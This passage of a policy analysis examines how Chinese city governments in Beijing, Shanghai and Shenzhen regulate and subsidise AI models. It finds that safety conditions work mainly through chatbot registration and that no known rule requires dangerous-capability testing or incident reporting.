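City officials have some power over releases. Before launching a public chatbot, a developer must give regulators access to it and get approval from both the provincial and national internet regulators, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024. Beijing and Shanghai have their own provincial-level regulators, so they take part in the decision, while Shenzhen's developers go through Guangdong's regulator.

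These checks follow the national question bank on content, discrimination and similar matters. Beijing's regulators could ask Zeng's institute for advice on a model's more dangerous tendencies, but there is no sign that they do, and the institute answers to the economy bureau. The central government, too, still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

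Subsidies depend on safety only through this registration process. Beijing's 2026 compute vouchers for new models and the model vouchers in its south-eastern development area both require registration. Other conditions in the 2025 and 2026 rules protect the city's money or the owners of data. None of the known rules requires tests for dangerous abilities or reports of serious incidents. Safety is not among the research fields that qualify for Beijing's best voucher rate, so even the city's own safety institute would probably have to apply for that rate under another field.

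Graylin's account of how regional leaders are promoted may explain this. He writes that their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Checking what chatbots say serves social stability. Testing whether a model will help with biological weapons does not improve a mayor's record unless something goes wrong, and it might annoy a company the city wants to keep.

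Governments may find it easier to fund safety work than to impose safety conditions. Several people Graylin spoke to argued that laboratories short of compute are more likely to cut corners on safety. None of the three cities seems to offer a compute voucher for safety testing. Shenzhen's voucher covers running a model only when the run checks a stage of training, so a developer could perhaps claim for safety tests of its own model, but an outside evaluator could not. Zhongguancun's 2025 draft proposed grants for builders of testing platforms, which is the closest any of these governments has come to paying for safety testing.
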